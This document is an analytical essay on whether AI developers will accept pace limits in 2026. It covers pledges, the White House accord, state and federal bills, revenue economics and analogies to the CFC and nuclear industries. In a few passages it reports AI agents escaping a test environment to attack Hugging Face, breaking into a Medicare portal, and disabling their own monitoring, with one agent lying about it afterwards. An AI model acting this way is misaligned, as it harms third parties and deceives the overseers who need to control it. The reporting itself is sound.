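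His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which concerned disclosure, whatever other companies did. The limits on speed were part of the other two steps, which depended on competitors and governments.

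OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that developers needed to pace frontier AI development, and said his company would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

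Others suspected a commercial motive. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Musk had an interest too, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

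An interest in the outcome doesn't make the warning false. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown would still delay every developer's income from better models, so it could cost the industry money even if no company fell behind its rivals.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed a law with five elements:

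- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a slower pace at the frontier

He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. He also repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

### A standards body without government oversight

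Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

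Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted a federal agency to supervise the body, but decided to proceed on their own after a draft executive order to that effect failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

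These are rules on working practice and disclosure. They might delay a release, but the reported plan includes no cap on how fast a company may improve its models. The companies also had not said what the authority could do if a member broke the rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the target for the authority's launch was the end of 2026 or early 2027. The companies had not publicly announced a launch by early December.

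### Four promises at the White House

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed an agreement with President Trump, known both as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 pledges, were not among them. The two-page text asks companies that train or deploy frontier models to establish four layers of oversight:

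1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
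4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the agreement allows for the measures to become law eventually but creates no new regulatory requirements itself.

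*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other. The White House announced no means of enforcing it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The terms did not include a slowdown, although three people whose companies signed had called for one two weeks earlier.

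Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the joint commitment "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, however, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails showed executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that account is right, OpenAI's staff saw the problem but could not make the company act. A board committee that hears directly from internal and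 external auditors might help, if it is willing to delay a product.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that a White House task force on AI began work in October and told developers to report incidents. At the start of December, the task force agreed the first deadlines with the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene its independent board committee.

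Companies could meet some of these deadlines without changing much. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a signed contract might be enough to meet the December deadline. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding, while Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. LaCasse also says that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, so "voluntary" is more accurate.

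The six companies agreed to outside auditors far sooner than the American chemical industry, which took more than a decade. But each AI company will hire its own auditor before the industry has a body to certify auditors, and has no deadline for publishing the auditor's findings. The first deadline has not passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies have kept the agreement.

### The Dumfries House Principles

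Developers also helped write ten principles for King Charles, who had invited industry leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The principles, published on 4 December, call for human accountability, a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, and prudence at the frontier.

The Dumfries House Principles are the weakest of the recent commitments. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the discussions, said in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that they were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. It lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants, while LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes several of the same companies as signatories. LaCasse adds that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Outsiders also can't measure "prudence", so a company could release models on any schedule and claim to be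 following it.

### Has restraint cost any company revenue?

Developers have sometimes held back a model, which is better evidence of restraint than signing a commitment. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it considered the model too dangerous. It released GPT-2 in stages over the rest of the year, as the blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. OpenAI did not yet sell access to its models, so it lost no sales, though it may have lost publicity and goodwill among researchers.

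OpenAI had much more to lose by August 2026, when it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. Any delay postponed revenue from a product customers were waiting for. The slowdown was brief, and OpenAI released an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company has not published an estimate of the delay's cost.

OpenAI has also put off selling its shares to the public this year while it works on safety, according to ABC News. The delay might cost its investors money, but it doesn't reduce what the company sells to customers. A company might also postpone an offering for financial reasons.

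Anthropic accepted a clearer limit on a product in April 2026, when it released an early version of Claude Mythos only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic may have lost fewer sales than this suggests, since a company short of computing power could not have served everyone anyway.

By November the restriction cost Anthropic even less. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore loses a sale only when a customer cannot get Mythos and does not want Fable.

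This resembles the foam-packaging makers, who gave up CFCs but kept selling nearly identical boxes. Fable provides a small replacement profit, which makes the restriction much easier to keep. The restriction might also protect Anthropic's profits. The company warned in its share prospectus that it could face large and unpredictable legal claims, and selling an unrestricted hacking tool to anyone who asked would add to that risk.

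Amodei claimed more broadly in his November essay that Anthropic has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. That is plausible, given Mythos. But Amodei heads a company that sold shares to the public that same month, and outsiders can't check his claim without knowing what Anthropic would otherwise have sold.

Companies may also lose some sales by cooperating with the government. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give officials up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before its release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). A company that finishes its own tests and then waits the full 30 days loses a month of the extra income the new model would bring, but it might lose nothing if it hands the model over while those tests are still running.

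Developers have probably given up some revenue by delaying or restricting particular models. The public record does not show that any of them has given up a large share of its sales or permanently kept a successful model off the market.

### What the November releases can and cannot show

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two months after its chief executive and OpenAI's led the calls to slow down. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same month. These releases do not establish that nobody slowed down.

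Anthropic's November release came 58 days after Amodei's essay. Developers usually need months to train and test a frontier model, so Anthropic had probably done much of the work before he published it. If the companies did change their plans in September, the effect should be easier to see in 2027.

Even then, we would have to compare the pace with what it would otherwise have been. Suppose a company's models had been doubling in capability every four months, by some agreed measure, and it slows down so that each doubling takes six. After a year, its best model is four times as capable as when it started, instead of eight times. But its customers see only a series of better models, much as they would have without the slowdown.

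Observers could also make the opposite mistake and see restraint in a company that releases fewer models while privately using its best system to build the next one. This process worries Amodei most, and a longer gap between releases could hide it, or even speed it up if the company moved computing power from serving customers to research.

Amodei also told readers to expect that "progress will still seem fast". He may be right, since progress could slow from a very high speed and still be fast. But his prediction means that rapid progress can't count as evidence against him, and outsiders have no agreed figure for judging whether Anthropic is following his call to slow down.

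Better evidence would include how much computing power each company devotes to training, how capable its unreleased models are, how much of its research is now done by AI systems, and how its schedule changed after September. The companies hold this information. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to see some of it, but unless those evaluators are free to report what they find, the public won't learn whether development slowed.

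## Do AI developers have the reasons that moved earlier industries?

AI developers have mostly made promises that required little sacrifice, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept limits that required much more. Earlier industries accepted such limits when they had a replacement to sell or faced a serious threat, and in many of them firms also feared being blamed for one another's accidents. AI developers share some of that fear and face growing threats, but they have almost nothing to sell in place of better models.

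### The restricted product is the business

When DuPont agreed to give up CFCs, they were a stagnant, low-margin line in a large company. Anthropic makes its money by selling access to its models, and its sales depend on those models getting better. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, 47 percent more than in the previous quarter and about 12 times as much as a year earlier.

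Much of the growth comes from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that a typical group of customers was spending roughly nine times as much as a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company in that position gives up far more by slowing down than DuPont did by leaving the CFC market.

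Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The payments are spread over many years, but Anthropic can afford them only if its revenue keeps rising. DuPont and its competitors, by contrast, had too many CFC factories and little reason to build more.

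In November, Amodei proposed speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, the development that worries him most. Those limits would also restrict work central to Anthropic's plans. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's share prospectus, concludes that using AI to build better AI is the core of its business plan. On that reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this effort fails. In the amended prospectus, the company says it may "imminently" reach what its own safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

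Google and Meta depend less on frontier models than Anthropic and OpenAI do. They earn most of their money from advertising, so slower development would threaten a smaller share of their income, much as the end of CFCs threatened only a small share of Hoechst's. But the calls for slower development came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the share of income at risk does not explain who made them. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI may be more worried about the technology, or they may expect a limit to cost them less than it appears to.

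### What a delay might cost

In a hypothetical case based on Anthropic's figures, revenue is growing by 47 percent a quarter when a delay stops all growth for one quarter. Growth then resumes at the same rate.

| Quarter | Revenue without a delay | Revenue with a delay | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $17.0 billion | $17.0 billion | – |
| First | $25.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
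| Second | $36.7 billion | $25.0 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Third | $54.0 billion | $36.7 billion | $17.3 billion |

The delay costs about $8 billion in the first quarter and $37 billion over three quarters, because the company stays a quarter behind. A company growing more slowly would lose less by waiting. At 20 percent growth, the first quarter's loss would be $3.4 billion.

These numbers probably overstate the cost. Anthropic's growth had already slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter, so it is unlikely to stay at 47 percent for long. Customers would also keep finding new uses for existing models during a delay. And profit would fall less than revenue, because a company that sells less also needs less computing power to serve its customers.

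Slower training might even save money in the short run. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. The company gave this as the main reason for its $567 million operating loss. If it trained fewer models, it could rent less of this capacity or use it to serve customers. The saving would shrink as the cheaper long-term capacity arrived.

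Anthropic has accepted at least one such delay. It said in its prospectus that it put off training a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is better evidence of restraint than a signed pledge. But Anthropic's models are its main asset, so it had a commercial reason to protect them, and the delay doesn't show that it would wait as long to protect only other people.

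### Would customers pay for a safer model?

An AI developer could in principle benefit from selling safer models, as DuPont did from selling new refrigerants. Customers who could no longer buy the most powerful unrestricted models would buy audited ones instead, perhaps at a higher price. Amodei has argued that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety.

Whether customers would pay for safety depends on whom it protects. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts will pay more for one that follows instructions and doesn't delete files. The bank gains almost nothing from a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the benefit goes to everyone. Refrigerator makers had the same reason not to buy DuPont's CFC substitutes before the law required them to.

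The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test of whether customers will switch AI providers over safety. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has built its brand on safety, so it should have gained if customers were willing to switch. Instead, its growth slowed sharply, and Mowshowitz judged that it had struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI.

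That is weak evidence against a market for safety, because other things changed too. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on the quality of Anthropic's models and mentions claims that customers use AI less in summer. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters. Large customers may take more than a few weeks to change suppliers. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating, which could partly be a late reaction to the incident, but price competition would explain it just as well.

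One large customer, the US government, has punished Anthropic for limiting how its models are used. The military wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. A divided appeals panel ruled for the Pentagon in September, and Anthropic wants the full appeals court to reconsider. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all.

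This is among the clearest cases of an AI developer risking sales to keep a limit. But the limit applied to how a customer could use the models, so it did not slow Anthropic's development of them. The case also suggests that a restricted model is not a substitute for a buyer who wants the capability the restriction removes.

Investors seem unsure whether safety helps or hurts a company's business. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to Anthropic's brand, but told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what the company can earn from its best models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth.

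A law could create the missing market for audited models, as the Montreal Protocol did for DuPont's substitute refrigerants. If nobody could sell a frontier model without an audit, customers would have to pay for audited models even if they didn't care about risks to other people. Developers that could pass an audit easily would have a commercial reason to support the law, and critics accuse them of supporting regulation for that reason.

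### Would rules favour the leading developers?

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture". He says the company is using fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Sacks also expects a regulator to create long queues of models waiting for approval and to handicap the United States against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

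*Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, gives the fullest version of the argument. Miller was responding to Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

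Miller thinks only rich companies could afford the tests and a ten-person start-up could not keep up with complicated rules. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would suffer most, and their customers would then have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic. This argument applies the theory of raising rivals' costs to AI.

Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that many of the laws the company supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also wanted rules that leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks.

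Exemptions answer the objection about start-ups fairly well. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take a quarter of annual revenue at a start-up with $20 million in sales, but only 1 percent at a company with $500 million. A law that applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue would raise the leaders' costs but not those of their smallest rivals, which is the opposite of what the theory requires.

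Amodei's answer is weaker for large open models. A threshold based on computing power would cover an open model as capable as Anthropic's, even if its developer earned little from it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a careful regulator would have to be stricter with open models from the start. That may be the right policy, since any harm they cause is also harder to undo, but it would still benefit companies that sell closed models.

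Kahn thinks the comparison with other industries favours regulation. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, although large chains probably find those rules easier to follow. But developing a frontier model costs much more than opening a restaurant, and the industry already has few competitors, so the added cost of regulation could matter more there.

Anthropic's lobbying for binding rules doesn't settle its motives, because a company that sincerely feared AI would ask for them, and so would one that wanted to exclude its rivals. The accusation that Anthropic wants to exclude rivals would become much more convincing if it fought to remove the exemptions for smaller firms, or supported tests that happened to suit its own methods.

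If Sacks is right, however, leading developers are more likely to accept rules, because they would profit from them. Eastern coal producers supported scrubbers for a similar reason. Developers would have reason to accept testing and licensing requirements, which can keep competitors out while leaving the leaders free to sell. But they would gain much less from a limit on how fast they may improve their own models, unless it also protected their lead.

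### What the law can do now

American companies already face several state laws, but stricter federal rules are still proposals. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main federal proposals.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it does or would do |
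|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Requires frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Requires annual independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | Would let the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
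| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Would require approval before an advanced model goes on sale |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The state laws mainly require disclosure and audits, which lose developers few sales. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about as much as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. A company earning that much would not delay a model to avoid the fine, although it might to avoid the publicity. Amodei says Anthropic supported all three laws, which suggests that it did not find them very threatening.

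Only the SAFE AI Act would directly allow the government to limit the speed of development. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that agreement is "elusive" and that technical progress has made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. The threat of a federal limit on development speed is therefore real but distant, closer to what DuPont faced in 1980 than in 1986.

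The president opposes legislation, but his administration still intervenes in developers' business. In June it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Anthropic has already lost federal customers because of its dispute with the administration over military use. Developers therefore have good reason to fear the executive branch, but they can't avoid that threat by becoming more cautious, since the Pentagon acted against Anthropic for imposing limits.

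The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act without a new law. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which could in principle make voluntary promises enforceable, because a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be deceiving its customers.

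The same power could discourage companies from making clear promises, because a published deadline is much easier to enforce than a promise of "prudence". Lawyers for Canadian chemical companies had a similar worry about their industry's first statement of principles.

### Lawsuits and insurance

OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI broke a California law against computer hacking, and that its models' autonomy is no excuse. If the courts agree, developers will have to treat their agents' actions as their own. Anthropic has warned investors about the uncertainty over which laws apply when a model causes harm.

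A second lawsuit seeks much more. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in November. They want a California court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Such an order would bind several rivals at once. But the plaintiffs rely on a law against unfair business practices, and a judge may well decide that legislators, not courts, should decide whether to halt an industry.

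Liability is also a poor deterrent for the largest disasters. Anthropic had access to $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September. If one of its models caused $1 trillion of damage, the company could pay about 15 percent of that before it ran out of money. Its owners would lose their whole investment, but they would also lose it in a disaster just big enough to ruin the company, so they have no financial reason to guard more carefully against the larger one.

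Insurers might normally close part of this gap by charging careless companies more, as nuclear operators' own insurer does using INPO's grades. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident would exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. An insurer that declines to cover such a risk has no premium to adjust and no reason to inspect the company's precautions.

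Insurers could still put pressure on developers by refusing to cover them, if the developers' customers insisted on insurance. Chemical companies had trouble getting insurance after Bhopal. Developers could also insure one another, as nuclear utilities do, which would give each of them a direct interest in the others' safety. They have the money for an initial fund, but they would first have to trust one another with details of their failures.

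### Do voluntary commitments hold off a law?

In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory, companies act early to weaken demand for a stricter law. This could explain the developers' promises, and the Joint Commitment partly fits it. Its six signatories accepted outside auditors while Congress was still divided, and Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" at the announcement. His remark suggests that voluntary safeguards make it easier for him to argue against legislation, whether or not the companies intended that.

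Some signatories have presented the agreement as preparation for something stronger. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it to reporters as "a start". Amodei asked for a binding law before and after he signed, and in June he wrote that Anthropic intended to back its legislative proposals with substantial funding. A company trying only to prevent regulation would not normally pay to promote it.

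Amodei also writes that Anthropic did not ask for strict rules earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have required useless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure first, to collect evidence for better laws later. He thinks that evidence now exists, particularly since Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a model could do in cyberattacks.

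This is a reasonable argument for moving in stages, but it also gave developers several years to grow without binding limits. Their promises can prepare for regulation as well as forestall it, since auditors and test methods that companies develop voluntarily would make a later law easier to apply. How companies respond when Congress votes on a strict bill will show which purpose they have. Those preparing for regulation would support the bill, while those forestalling it would cite their existing commitments as a reason to wait, as Canada's chemical association increasingly did.

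### Who takes the blame for an accident?

OpenAI's agents account for most of the publicly known incidents in 2026, partly because OpenAI has disclosed so many of them. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company had described 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

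Later that month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent then falsely denied doing so. These cases did less damage than the intrusions, but they involved controls that the Joint Commitment asks companies to maintain.

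The immediate consequences of the Hugging Face intrusion fell mainly on OpenAI. It was the defendant in the class action, and the press scrutinized its security record. It also paused parts of its training for two weeks. In mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added new controls, including closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and stricter barriers between test systems and the internet. OpenAI said the changes were also a response to its unreleased model Astra, which had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk under the company's own framework.

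The political consequences spread further. The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic as well as OpenAI, the Joint Commitment covered six companies, and Public Citizen's lawsuit named five. Amodei used the intrusion to argue for limits on every developer, including his own company. Officials apparently treat an accident at one company as evidence about the technology as a whole, much as nuclear operators feared would happen after Three Mile Island.

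We have little market evidence on whether investors do the same. Barnett and King could track hundreds of listed chemical firms after an accident, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July. Google and Meta did, though their other businesses are so large that a small effect would be hard to detect. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so researchers can now measure how an accident at OpenAI affects their price.

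The share sale suggests that investors were not very worried. Anthropic raised about $81 billion four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Anthropic had warned buyers in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors may have doubted the warning, or they may have decided that the likely profits were worth a risk they could not avoid by choosing different shares.

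Public opinion gives developers another shared problem. Kahn describes the American public's view of AI as overwhelmingly negative, and the investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei's warnings for part of this. Baker fears the hostility is making it harder to build data centres, which would hurt every developer. Amodei calls the public's hostility "a crisis of trust" and says the industry has not yet delivered the benefits it promised. He thinks opposition to data centres mostly reflects wider anxiety about the economy.

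If Amodei is right about the data centres, shared reputation gives developers a weaker reason for restraint than it gave nuclear operators. People near a nuclear plant mainly feared an accident, so preventing accidents addressed their concern. A slower release schedule or a better audit would not reassure people who dislike AI because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills. Developers might instead cover higher electricity costs, as Anthropic has already pledged to do.

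### Pressure from staff

Earlier industries seldom had to worry that their own experts would quit and denounce them publicly. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to the danger then surged. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

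Staff at AI developers have more influence over their companies than most employees do. A frontier developer depends on a small number of researchers, who can easily find work with a competitor. They also understand the risks well enough to contradict the company in public. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that concern about catastrophic risk exists "within our organization".

Resignations can also remove the people most likely to object. In October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If only a handful leave, the companies lose some critics and replace them. A company would be forced to slow down only if many people left, or if those who left were essential to its next model.

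Staff who stay can find it risky to speak up. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell outside evaluators.

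Employees' influence may also decline as models do more of their work, because a company that needs fewer researchers would lose less if some of them left. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

### Founders who can outvote investors

Public shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to go faster. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the vote on most stockholder matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

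This arrangement lets the founders accept a delay that other shareholders would oppose, a protection DuPont's managers did not have. But the founders could equally use their votes to speed up. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. He also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

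The founders' votes do not protect them from every financial pressure. Anthropic still has to pay for computing power, and its staff can leave for a competitor if its models fall behind. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, tells investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not yet reported a quarter's results as a listed company, so it has not had to choose between pausing a release and meeting a revenue target in front of public shareholders.

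## Could rival AI developers agree on a limit and enforce it?

Founders who can outvote their shareholders can accept a delay, but they may still lose customers to any competitor that keeps going. A joint limit would solve that problem only if it covered the right competitors, someone could verify compliance, developers would lose more than they gained by breaking it, and antitrust law allowed it. AI developers do not yet fully meet any of these conditions.

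### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta has enough money and computing power to win customers from developers that slow down. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). On 15 September, three days after Amodei's first essay, Zuckerberg said that competition and liability gave each company enough reason to act on safety by itself (CNA, 2026, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*). Two weeks later he signed the Joint Commitment. He had reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

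These positions can be reconciled. A standards body could impose rules on Meta that its competitors had helped to write, whereas under the Joint Commitment each company runs its own controls, hires its own auditor, and doesn't have to slow down. Zuckerberg could sign it while still believing that each company should act alone, so his signature is little evidence that Meta would agree to a joint limit on development speed.

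Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has called the industry's turn towards caution responsible rather than self-interested. But Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, notes that neither Microsoft nor Meta had publicly accepted Amodei's proposal to coordinate. In the five-firm example at the start, a single outsider that took the others' customers turned each firm's gain of 20 into a loss of 5.

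### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. These trail the leading American models by some months, and many customers pay extra for the American models because of that gap. If American developers slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the gap would shrink and more customers would find the cheaper models good enough.

Suppose the leading American developers are eight months ahead of a Chinese developer, and both are progressing at the same pace. If the Americans slow down by a third and the Chinese developer does not, it gains four months on them each year and catches up in two years.

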